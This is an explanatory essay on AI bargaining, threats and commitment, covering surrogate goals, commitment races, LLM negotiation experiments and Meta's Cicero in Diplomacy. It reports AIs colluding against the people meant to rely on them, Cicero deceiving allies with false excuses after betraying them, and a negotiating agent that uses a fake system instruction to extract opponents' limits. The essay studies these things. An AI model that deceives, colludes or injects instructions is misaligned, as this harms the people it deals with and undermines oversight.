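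A policy of refusing cannot deter a side that gives a warning rather than a threat, because that side wants to punish anyway, and the target would lose 10 each time. A threatener therefore has a reason to pass off its threats as warnings.

A narrower kind of refusal partly avoids these problems. Schelling describes trade negotiators whose instructions cover only the tariffs on cheese and cars. If they have no authority even to consider other goods, the other side gains nothing by threatening to raise tariffs on those goods. The designer of a bargaining agent could limit its authority similarly, without having to define what counts as a threat.

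### Programs that read each other

A threatener that could read the target's program would be unlikely to overlook the target's policy. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player could do better by submitting a different program.

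*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In the ordinary game, both defect. But if both submit Tennenholtz's CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, both get 3, and a player who switched to a different program would get at most 1. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses CliqueBot to show how reading code can make cooperation stable.

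CliqueBot is fragile because a single extra space in the other program makes it defect. A more robust program, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Earlier work by Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the permitted proof length is large enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

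Letting programs read each other's code does not determine whether one gives in to the other's threats. In the threat game, one equilibrium pairs a program that always threatens and punishes refusal with one that always complies, and another pairs a program that never threatens with one that always refuses. More generally, Sauerberg and Oesterheld explain that many kinds of commitment can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee on its own, so the players still have to agree on an outcome.

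Proving things about another program is also hard in practice. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, a 2025 paper, proposes using language models to estimate what a program does without proving it. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only partial information about each other, as when one AI can question another but cannot see its weights, the numbers it learned in training. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. They see this as a possible danger because AIs that are supposed to check each other's work might cooperate against the people relying on them.

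### Commitment races

If the first visible commitment wins, each side has a reason to commit quickly. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents which choose purely by expected consequences may want to commit as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can lead to disaster. Such agents do not care whether their present options result from someone else's past bad behaviour, so another party's earlier commitment can influence them even if it was made to exploit them. Kokotajlo described his claims as strong but weakly held.

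Suppose each driver in chicken can secretly commit to daring, and the other finds out only after a delay. A driver who finds out in time swerves, and two uncommitted drivers both swerve. Let *r* be the chance that the other driver has already committed without the first driver knowing. Committing is worth 5(1 − *r*) − 9*r* on average, and waiting is worth 3(1 − *r*) + *r*, so committing is better when *r* is below 1/6. If both drivers think it is, both commit and get −9.

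The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization that works on preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between AIs, gives a similar example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can check what the other has done, so their demands add up to 120 per cent.

If an AI demands 60 per cent but backs down when it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment, an opponent that knows this could exploit it by making a high demand. Each AI may therefore prefer an unconditional commitment, even though a conditional one might seem safer.

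Some researchers expect highly capable AIs to recognize this trap and avoid it. Others reply that an AI could be good at solving problems alone, or at cooperating when everyone wants the same thing, and still fall into it. People might also make bad commitments on an AI's behalf before it can reason about them.

### Surrogate goals

Refusal policies aim to prevent threats, whereas a surrogate goal makes failed threats less harmful. An agent adopts this harmless extra goal so that threats target it instead of what matters. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann introduced the name in a 2017 blog post.

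In Baumann's example, an agent that wants to survive also starts to care strongly about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across from existing. Somebody who would have threatened to kill the agent can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If the agent refuses and the threatener follows through, the only result is a useless sphere.

The threat game shows how surrogate punishments can benefit an AI agent's owner. Suppose the agent acts for its owner and refuses one threat in four. To carry out a surrogate punishment, the threatener burns 2 units of its own money, which costs it as much as an ordinary punishment but does the owner no harm. The agent treats both punishments as equally bad, so it refuses both kinds of threat equally often.

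| | Threatener, either threat | Owner, ordinary threat | Owner, surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| Agent refuses and the threatener punishes | −2 | −10 | 0 |
| Average | 2.5 | −5.5 | −3 |

The owner gains 2.5 on average and the threatener loses nothing. Neither side does worse than before, however often the agent refuses. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that benefits some or all of them and harms none, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer developed the general theory in 2022.

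Safe Pareto improvements do not have to involve a new goal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider a version of chicken in which the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never choose this unprompted, but the drivers can sign a binding agreement to play chicken with tokens and let the result determine what they actually do and what they pay each other. If both tokens are "dare", the drivers crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, which is worth −2 to each on average instead of −9. For any other result, the second driver concedes and the first pays compensation, which is larger if the second driver was the one who dared. The driver who dares alone then gets 5 and the other gets 3 instead of 1, while two swerves yield 4 each instead of 3.

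Every payoff has moved halfway towards 5. The drivers face the same strategic problem as before, so they have no obvious reason to play differently. No result is worse for either of them. They can sign such an agreement without agreeing on who would have won the original game. But several such agreements may be possible, and the drivers may disagree about which to sign.

Another method is for each side's program to include a plan for renegotiation. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that demand 50 and 80 per cent of the influence over a successor. Under their original programs, one of them would set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, both keep their demands, but the programs switch to a less destructive conflict if the demands clash.

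### When a threatener would go along

The threatener has to expect surrogate threats to work at least as well as ordinary ones. In the table it is indifferent between the two, so it might still make an ordinary threat. If carrying out the surrogate threat lowered its payoff by 1.9 instead of 2, its average payoff would rise from 2.5 to 2.525, giving it a slight reason to switch. Baumann warns against making surrogate threats much more attractive than ordinary ones, which would encourage extortion. Making them less attractive would give the threatener a reason to keep making ordinary threats, or to punish the agent for adopting the goal.

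The threatener also has to believe that the agent cares about the surrogate goal. It has good reason to doubt this, because the owner would benefit if the agent only pretended to care. The owner loses nothing when the agent refuses a surrogate threat and loses 4 when it complies, so the owner would prefer the agent to refuse every time. The threatener would then lose 2 on each surrogate threat and would return to ordinary ones.

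The Center on Long-Term Risk also points out that agents may make higher demands if they expect a safe Pareto improvement to soften any conflict. The other side may therefore accept one only if doing so does not encourage higher demands. The Center suggests that an agent may have to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitment, so that it sets its demands while it still has something to lose from the threats.

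The table assumes that the threatener cares only about what it gains and what the punishment costs it. A human threatener may also want to hurt the target out of anger, and burning money does not satisfy that desire.

### A test with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (April 2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could treat surrogate threats like ordinary ones. The models were older than the study and included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In a typical scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner pay for a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn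 the same amount of its own money. All the threats were scripted and aimed at the person the model was acting for.

In preliminary tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Even strong models often gave in as much to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore wrote instructions that made the responses more varied and told the models not to give in to pointless threats. How often the models gave in afterwards is thus poor evidence of how they would behave without these instructions.

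The study compared three main methods. The simplest explained surrogate goals in the prompt. Another used three separate prompts, in which the model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The third was fine-tuning, or further training, which the researchers applied to GPT-3.5 in April 2024. They sampled 20 responses to each scenario and compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

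Fine-tuning and the three-prompt method produced close matches, and the simple prompt did much worse. With GPT-3.5, however, the three-prompt method gave valid responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model often refused to rewrite the threat. The researchers also used 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, to check whether the models had started protecting money for its own sake. In these scenarios, the three-prompt method changed behaviour by about 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9.

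These results suggest that a model can carry out the target's side of a surrogate goal, at least when it can only give in or refuse. The study had no threatener who could choose between threats, so it did not test whether one would choose the threat to burn money over the threat to spread rumours.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk's model

In June 2026, the Center published DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a broader model of how AIs might bargain when they can make binding commitments. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, dispute a resource, and each eventually commits to a program that will bargain on its behalf. The model divides events at a time *T*, when both first know which program the other has chosen.

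After *T*, the programs announce their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, Alice and Bob divide the resource accordingly. If they are incompatible, as when Alice's program demands 50 per cent and Bob's demands 70, each program carries out its fallback, which may be to fight. The programs can respond to each other. For example, Alice's might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually accept this, and otherwise demand at least half.

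Before *T*, each AI can commit to limits on its future program, such as never accepting less than half. It can also spend time thinking or developing new ways to commit itself, and it can open or close channels for learning about the other's commitments. Alice might close hers to show Bob that he cannot influence her by committing first, much as Schelling's bargainer benefits from being unable to receive letters. But if Bob does the same, both could commit to incompatible demands.

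The model assumes that all commitments are fully credible, that neither side has private information in Fearon's sense, and that only two agents interact at a time. It leaves out the choices of the AIs' developers and, because it has only two agents, does not explicitly account for reputation. DiGiovanni considers these substantial simplifications. However, he does not assume that the AIs commit simultaneously, follow a particular decision theory or have well-calibrated beliefs about each other's commitments.

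Alice and Bob may not reach a Nash equilibrium in this model, because their beliefs about each other may be wrong. In an equilibrium, each program is the best response to the program the other side actually chose. Before *T*, Alice can respond only to the program she expects Bob to choose. If she expects him to accept 50 per cent and he expects her to accept 30, she may commit to demanding 50 per cent and he may commit to demanding 70. Both choices are sensible given their expectations, but each player would have chosen differently had they known the other's program. DiGiovanni leaves his full case for dropping the equilibrium assumption to a later essay.

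DiGiovanni's model excludes both of Fearon's main causes of war, but conflict is still possible because each side can bind itself before it knows what the other has done. Because the model allows mistaken expectations, it rules out few outcomes. It also does not show how often such conflicts would happen.

### What a human adversary cannot offer

Program equilibrium requires each side's program to have access to the other's, but a human adversary has no source code to share. An AI can study a person's words, contracts and past behaviour, but these cannot prove what the person will do next. The same problem affects renegotiation between programs and the later phase of DiGiovanni's model, in which each side knows the other's program. A person could delegate the negotiation to a published program, but the AI would then be bargaining with that program instead of the person.

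Refusal policies and surrogate goals require the threatener to know how the agent will respond, but they don't require the agent to inspect the threatener. People may be able to learn how software will respond more easily than how another person will. With access to a copy of the agent, they could threaten it thousands of times and count how often it gave in. This testing could show them a refusal policy clearly enough to deter them, but it could also help them find the wording most likely to make the agent give in. They would still need to know that the agent they faced matched the copy they had tested.

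Schelling's commitment devices work without either side inspecting the other's reasoning. A person can make an enforceable bet or start a process that may end in disaster, and an AI can respond to evidence that they have done so. A person and an AI could therefore enter a commitment race, which would be especially dangerous if the AI could commit itself faster than the person could check what it had done.

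## Laboratory games between people and machines

In Fearon's model, a side that does not know what war would cost its opponent may do best to make a low offer and accept some risk of fighting. In 2013, Pynadath, Wang and Marsella tested whether people bargain this way. For *Computational Models of Human Behavior in Wartime Negotiations*, they recruited 240 people online to play two war games against a program.

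### Two war games

In both games, the person and the program disputed a territory, and only the program had access to the odds in battle. Every person played each game twice, starting once with 72 per cent of the territory and once with 28. If a game had no result after 15 rounds, each side kept its starting share.

One game came from a 2004 model by Powell. In each round, the person offered the program a share of the territory, and the program accepted, rejected or attacked. If it rejected the offer, the person could attack. In a battle, both sides lost troops and each had a 10 per cent chance of collapsing. If only one side collapsed, it lost everything. Each side would therefore win about half of the wars fought to the end.

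The other game came from a 2003 model by the political scientist Branislav Slantchev. The two sides took turns making offers, and every rejection led to a battle. Each battle moved a marker one step along a scale from 0, where the person lost all the territory, to 10, where the person won it all. The marker started at 3, and the person had a 30 per cent chance of winning each battle. If the sides had unlimited time and never settled, the person would win about one war in 400.

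In the Powell game, a program that held 28 per cent attacked in every round until the person's offer passed a threshold it calculated from the odds. A program that held 72 per cent had more to lose, so it rejected poor offers without attacking. The program never announced its strategy, so people had to infer the threat from its moves.

People followed most of the predictions that Pynadath and colleagues drew from the two models, but not all of them.

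| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| People raise their offers step by step to find the lowest one the program will accept | Offers rose more often than they fell or stayed the same |
| The longer a dispute lasts, the less the person gets in the settlement | True, but the link was weak (a correlation of −0.20) |
| Fewer Powell games than Slantchev games end in a settlement | 48 per cent against 61 per cent |
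| People offer less after winning a battle than after losing one | 32 per cent of the territory against 36 |
| People who start with more territory offer less | First offers of 28 per cent against 34 |
| Powell games settle sooner, because they reveal less | They settled later, after 3.1 rounds against 2.0 |
| People offer less in the Powell game | They offered slightly more, 36 per cent against 33 |
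| People with a favourable attitude to war attack more and concede less | Almost no link |

People searched for the program's limit much as the theory predicts, but they seem to have misjudged how much there was to learn. Pynadath and colleagues suggest that people kept probing in the Powell game because they did not realize the limit never changed, and that in the Slantchev game they may have felt too sure of the limit after a single counteroffer. Average offers may have been higher in the Powell game because it lasted longer and people raised their offers as the rounds went on.

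In the Powell game, people made lower offers after the program attacked them than after it rejected an offer. Being attacked may have made people less willing to concede, or they may have offered less because they had more to lose. The program attacked only when the person had started with 72 per cent of the territory, and people with that much offered less from the beginning. Random attacks would have separated these explanations.

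### Extortion without words

A program can also put pressure on a person without attacking. In 2012, the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can force the other to accept an unequal share of the gains from cooperation. The player applying the pressure needs to remember only the previous round.

Take the payoffs from the CliqueBot example: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. Suppose that a program defects in the opening round and then follows this rule:

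| Previous round | Chance that the program cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 9/13 (69 per cent) |
| Only the person cooperated | 7/13 (54 per cent) |
| Only the program cooperated | 0 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the person always cooperates, the program ends up cooperating in 7 rounds out of 11. The person then gets 3 × 7/11 = 1.91 per round on average, and the program gets 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73. The same calculation for other ways of playing gives these long-run averages:

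| The person | Program's payoff | Person's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Cooperates half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Never cooperates | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each player would get 1 from mutual defection, and whatever the person does, the program's gain above 1 is three times the person's. The person earns the most by always cooperating, but this also puts the program furthest ahead. In effect, the program threatens to defect unless the person cooperates, and it keeps most of the gains. Its code fixes its behaviour, so it is as firmly bound to carry out its threat as any threatener in Schelling's examples.

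The person can punish the program only by taking a loss too. Someone who switches from always cooperating to cooperating half the time loses 0.39 per round, and the program loses 1.16.

Extortion fails against another extortioner. Two copies of this program would both defect in the first round and never cooperate afterwards. More generally, *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) points out that two extortioners keep each other's gains at zero.

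### How people responded to extortion

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested this strategy on people. Sixty first-year biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds against one of four programs. Sixteen faced the program described above, and 14 faced a milder extortioner. The other 30 faced generous programs, which also rewarded cooperation but let the person come out ahead. The researchers did not tell the students how many rounds there would be or that they were playing against a program.

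Both extortionate programs earned more than the people they played. The harsher one made about 19 cents per round, while its opponents made about 13. But the generous programs earned around 24 cents, because people cooperated with them in 68 per cent of rounds, compared with 34 per cent for the extortionate programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people playing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those playing generous ones.

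Against the harsher program, each 10-point drop in a person's cooperation rate cost the person 1.1 cents per round and the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusal to cooperate as punishment. More than half of the students said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

A simpler explanation is that people copied their opponent. They cooperated 81 per cent of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 22 per cent after it had defected. Both extortionate programs opened by defecting and never cooperated after mutual defection, so anyone who repeated the opponent's last move would soon have been stuck in mutual defection, even without noticing that the terms were unfair. The generous programs opened by cooperating and sometimes cooperated again after mutual defection, so a person who copied them could return to mutual cooperation.

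People may also have needed more time to work out what the program was doing. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) raises this objection and notes that people take longer to recognize a strategy with random moves than a fixed one. Hilbe and colleagues had already considered this possibility and argued that the generous programs were just as complex and rewarded cooperation similarly. This does not fully answer the objection, because a person who kept defecting against an extortionate program saw only defection in return and had nothing to learn from. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) later reported the opposite result in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. Whether extortion succeeds against people therefore seems to depend on how the experimenter sets up the game.

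People also try to extort each other. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that extortion succeeded only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, attempts at extortion caused cooperation to break down. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, extortionate players in a stronger position earned 27.1 cents per round, compared with 22.1 for equally strong players who did not extort and 16.1 for the extortioners' partners.

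Some human extortioners were as unyielding as a program. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortioners did not become more cooperative when their partners resisted at a cost to themselves. The extortioners earned more than the generous players only because the experimenters paid a €10 bonus for outdoing a partner.

The target in all these experiments was a person, so they do not show whether a language model would give in to extortion. They do show that an AI would probably face some human opponents who try extortion and persist with it. A model that maximized its points against the program described above would always cooperate. A model that had learned from human behaviour might defect, which would leave both sides with fewer points.

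### Refusing an offer

In bargaining over money, each side's main threat is to refuse. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) describes a bargaining experiment held in March 2026 with 78 people at the University of Osaka. A third of them bargained with each other, and the rest with OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4. Everyone played ten rounds.

In each round, two players divided 100 points. The first player made an offer. If the second refused, the second made a counteroffer. If the first refused that, the first made a final offer. If the second refused that too, both got nothing. Each refusal reduced the value of the first player's points to 60 per cent of what it had been, and the second player's to 40 per cent.

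Backward induction shows what players who cared only about points would do. In the last stage, the second player would accept almost anything, so the first could keep nearly all 100 points, worth 36 after two delays. In the middle stage, the second player would therefore have to offer 60 points, which are also worth 36 after one delay (0.6 × 60). That would leave the second player with 40 points, worth 16 (0.4 × 40). So the first player should open by offering about 16 points, and the second should accept.

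Hardly anyone played this way. People offered GPT-5.4 an average of 38 points, and the model often turned down offers worth more than it could expect from refusing. Fu and colleagues measured this by giving the model every possible offer 100 times outside the experiment. When it refused, it usually proposed that the person take 60 points, which would leave the model with 16 after the delay. Yet it turned down an offer of 24 points seven times in ten.

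| Person's opening offer | How often GPT-5.4 accepted | Person's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30 per cent | 48.0 |
| 30 | 62 per cent | 57.1 |
| 34 | 84 per cent | 61.2 |
| 38 | 98 per cent | 61.5 |

The last column assumes that the person accepts the usual counteroffer, which is worth 36. The best of these offers is 38, more than twice the theoretical 16. A tendency to refuse that looks irrational in a single round therefore benefits the model if it leads people to offer more. The model had no memory between rounds, but people faced it in all ten and could learn what it would accept.

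People may have been generous to the model out of a habit of fairness rather than because of its refusals, since they offered other people even more, about 42 points. Across the whole experiment, opening offers fell by almost a point per round as players gained experience.

GPT-5.4 does not seem to have followed a consistent strategy either. When asked to explain an opening offer of 40, it reasoned correctly that the second player would do better to accept any offer of at least 17 than to refuse. But it often refused such offers when it was the second player.

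People faced similar pressure when the model moved first. It offered them 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds. When the model's points went to nobody, people refused 18 of its 130 offers and lost points each time. In their counteroffers, they asked to keep 81 points on average, but the delay would have reduced that to about 32, less than the 40 they had usually just refused.

People accepted 86 per cent of unequal offers from the model and 85 per cent of those from other people. But in the last five rounds, they were more likely to refuse another person's unequal offer than the model's. They also reported less anger towards the model. However, Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from people.

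Some of the people who faced GPT-5.4 played under a different payment rule. Half the time, each received what the model had earned against another participant, so refusing an offer could cost a fellow student money. Under this rule, they accepted 98 per cent of the model's unequal offers. People may therefore punish an AI less readily when someone else would lose money.

### Concession and aggression among models

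GPT-5.4 refused more often than its interests required, but older models tended to concede. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared 216 people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models from May 2024. They also wrote a Bayesian agent, a program that narrows down what the other players might want after each acceptance or refusal.

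Groups of three traded coloured chips. Everyone valued a green chip at 50 cents, but each player had a private value for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. Players took turns proposing a trade, which the other two could accept or refuse. Each group contained only one kind of player, so no person played against a model.

The Bayesian agents demanded a lot, and the others often refused. Even so, the Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 per cent of the greatest possible gains, more than any other kind of player. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59 per cent and GPT-4o 62 per cent. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, while the language models sometimes offered up to five chips for one and proposed trades that would leave them worse off.

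Qian and colleagues warn that a more demanding opponent could exploit this tendency. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test it. A player who refused only had to wait for another trade, and nobody could punish them for refusing.

A larger competition included more aggressive opponents, though these were also models. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, asked 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations with each other. Some were over a price, and others were over several issues in a tenancy or a job. Every agent had been told that it could walk away.

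The researchers had another model score each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Agents with warmer instructions reached deals more often, but got less from them when haggling over a price or settling several issues. Agents with more dominant instructions got more out of their deals. Which approach gains more overall depends on how often the other side walks away. For example, an agent that takes 70 per cent of the gains but reaches a deal only half the time averages 35 per cent, while one that takes 45 per cent and reaches a deal four times out of five averages 36 per cent.

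One entrant told an agent called "The Art of the Deal" to win by ruthless tactics, without regard for fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled to gain much for itself, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), which covers a later version of the study with over 180,000 negotiations. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", was warm but determined to get as much as possible, and it did well.

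These results suggest that aggression can backfire against a language model that is free to leave. They are weaker evidence about threats, because a negotiator can be ruthless without making threats, and an agent that walked away risked only losing a deal. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so their reactions may be specific to that model.

The competition also showed that a model can be exploited without pressure. An agent called "Inject+Voss" sent its opponents a message disguised as a system instruction, asking them to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one, and promising that "Inject+Voss" would not see the answers. Opponents often revealed their limits, and the agent then held out for better terms. An adversary who can extract such private information has less need to make threats.

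Vaccaro and colleagues also had people negotiate against the agents. By the time of their 2025 paper, 259 people had completed 1,550 of these negotiations, and the researchers were still collecting data. People's satisfaction ratings tended to agree with those of AI agents. This supports the idea that people and models like similar negotiating styles, but it does not show how a model responds to an aggressive person.

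### Small stakes and simple rules

The people in these games had little to lose. In Osaka, an offer of 40 points was worth 1,600 yen, paid only if the experimenters drew that round for payment. The German students earned between about €18 and €27 on average, including €10 for turning up. A person who refused a bad offer gave up part of a possible gain, whereas a government that defies a threat may lose things it already has. The 2013 war games came closest to this because people could lose territory they started with, though the territory was simulated.

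The models had even less at stake, since under the main payment rule in Osaka, GPT-5.4's points had no effect on anyone's earnings. The experimenters gave it the rules of the game but no other goal. Its willingness to refuse 24 points is therefore poor evidence of what it would do if a refusal could harm the person or company it represented.

Fixed rules also remove most of the uncertainty about whether a threat is credible. When somebody refused the final offer in Osaka, the software gave both players nothing, and neither could change their mind. The extortionate programs also followed a fixed strategy, whereas the threatener in the small threat game was free to back down. None of these experiments had a person threaten a model with a specific punishment for refusing and then choose whether to carry it out.

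The players in the war games and the prisoner's dilemma also could not explain themselves, set a deadline, offer an excuse for backing down or promise that compliance would end the pressure. The program in the Powell game could attack or reject an offer, but it could not warn the person before attacking. A low offer after an attack could mean that the person was angry, or that they had not understood what the program would accept.

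## Diplomacy games played among people

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players control the European powers on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who captures 18 of them wins outright. Before each move, the players talk privately in pairs and can make any promise or threat. They then write orders for their armies and fleets and reveal them at the same time. The rules don't require anyone to keep a promise. Equally supported units block each other, so a player can rarely advance without help from someone who may be planning to attack them.

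Players can therefore do much of what the laboratory games ruled out. One player can tell another to leave Belgium by autumn or face a joint attack, offer them an excuse for retreating, and later decide whether to carry out the threat. Players can hide their intentions and their deals with others, but not their military strength, because every unit's position is public. The rules provide no way to make a threat binding, so its credibility depends on the position and past behaviour of the player making it.

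### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

In November 2022, Meta announced Cicero, an agent that plays Diplomacy in ordinary English. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe how it combined a language model, which wrote the messages, with a planner, which chose the moves. The language model was small by today's standards. The researchers trained it on internet text and then on nearly 13 million messages from about 40,000 online games.

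Cicero began each turn by predicting what every player would do, based on how people had behaved after similar conversations in similar positions. An agent that relied only on such predictions would be easy to exploit. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) gives the example of an opponent who writes that they are glad the agent agreed to move its unit out of Paris. In past games, people sent such messages only after a real agreement, so an agent that imitates people might leave Paris even if that is a blunder.

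The planner corrected for this by assuming that players want a good result but also tend to act as people usually do. It gave each action a probability proportional to *τ* × e^(*Q*/*λ*), where *τ* is the action's probability in the human-like prediction and *Q* is its expected payoff. The larger *λ* is, the more closely the planner follows the human-like prediction.

Suppose that, after the message about Paris, the human-like prediction is an 80 per cent chance of leaving and a 20 per cent chance of staying. Leaving is worth 0.1 and staying is worth 0.3.

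| *λ* | Chance of leaving Paris | Chance of staying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 per cent | 23 per cent |
| 0.1 | 35 per cent | 65 per cent |
| 0.02 | under 0.1 per cent | over 99.9 per cent |

Cicero made a similar trade-off when choosing its own move, but with *λ* at only 0.003, and it used larger values to predict other players' moves. A message could therefore greatly change its predictions of their moves without leading it to choose a bad move itself.

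The payoffs came from a model that had learned to judge positions by playing against itself, with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour. The penalty mattered because an earlier agent that learned only from self-play had not learned what human allies expect, so it did badly in games with several people, even without messages.

To turn its plan into messages, Cicero gave the language model the move it intended to make and, of the moves the recipient might plausibly make, the one that would help Cicero most. The language model wrote several candidate messages to fit these moves. Filters removed nonsense, messages that contradicted the plan, and messages that would lower Cicero's expected payoff, such as one telling a victim where Cicero was about to attack. Cicero revised its plan every time it sent or received a message.

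### Results against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, while its opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

League games ended after the game year 1908, and each player's score was proportional to the square of their number of supply centres. For example, if six players held 10, 8, 6, 5, 3 and 2 centres and the seventh had none, the leader would score 100/238, or 42 per cent. Seven equally good players would average 14.3 per cent.

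Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that this favours computers and people might still do better in longer games. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped Cicero's mistakes go unnoticed.

The researchers did not tell players when a game included an AI. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that in earlier experiments without messages, several people had tried to identify the AI so that they could attack it. The league results therefore show how Cicero fared against people who thought it was another person.

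### Threats and betrayal

Cicero's design and individual examples are better evidence of how it responded to threats than its league scores. The scores do not show how often people threatened Cicero or how often it gave in.

Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero, playing France, offers England a truce, and they show how it would respond to three possible replies. If England accepts, Cicero expects it to withdraw and pulls back its own forces. If England says that it cannot trust Cicero, Cicero puts the chance of an attack at about 90 per cent, keeps its armies on the coast and attacks Edinburgh. If England agrees to withdraw only if Cicero's armies leave Kiel and Holland, Cicero still pursues the truce by pulling back its fleet, but it keeps the armies where they are because moving them would leave it too exposed.

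Cicero also refused a demand in a test game against one of the researchers, who was playing Turkey and insisted on having Tunis. It suggested that Turkey take Serbia and Rome instead, and when the researcher objected that these were impossible targets, it explained how to reach Rome. The researcher then agreed. Turkey had not threatened any particular punishment, so Cicero was resisting a demand rather than a threat.

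Cicero's design suggests that it would respond better to a threat of immediate attack than to a threat to retaliate for the rest of the game. A threat to attack that same turn would raise Cicero's estimate of the chance of an attack, and the planner would lower the estimate again if attacking would hurt the threatener. This is a rough way to detect empty threats. Long-term threats would have less effect because Cicero considered messages only in terms of the current turn's moves, and the model that judged positions ignored what players had said. Cicero could not work out that breaking a promise now would lose it an ally three turns later.

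When Cicero itself betrayed an ally, it usually went silent first, according to Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop it (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026, in *AI Finds A Way*). Once Cicero had decided to attack, any message consistent with its plan would have warned the ally, so its filters rejected every candidate message. If it still needed the ally afterwards, it often claimed not to have seen their message in time. People tended to accept this excuse the first time, and Cicero kept both the gain and the ally. It probably learned the excuse from human players, who often say something similar after a silence.

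Zijlstra also played against Diplodocus, a Meta agent for a version of the game without messages. In one game, Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players normally treat as an act of war. It then appeared to signal friendship by building fleets and repeatedly supporting his units when they did not need support. After he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, it launched a crippling attack. These are one expert's recollections, so they show that people can fall for such moves but not how often they do.

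### Agents that punish broken agreements

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) at the AI laboratory DeepMind studied retaliation more systematically, in games with no human players. They took agents that could play Diplomacy without messages and let them make agreements in pairs about the next turn. One set of rules let two agents agree not to attack each other, and the other let them agree on the exact moves both would make. When agreements were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not.

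The researchers then allowed agents to break their agreements. Agents that broke an agreement whenever doing so seemed to benefit them won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

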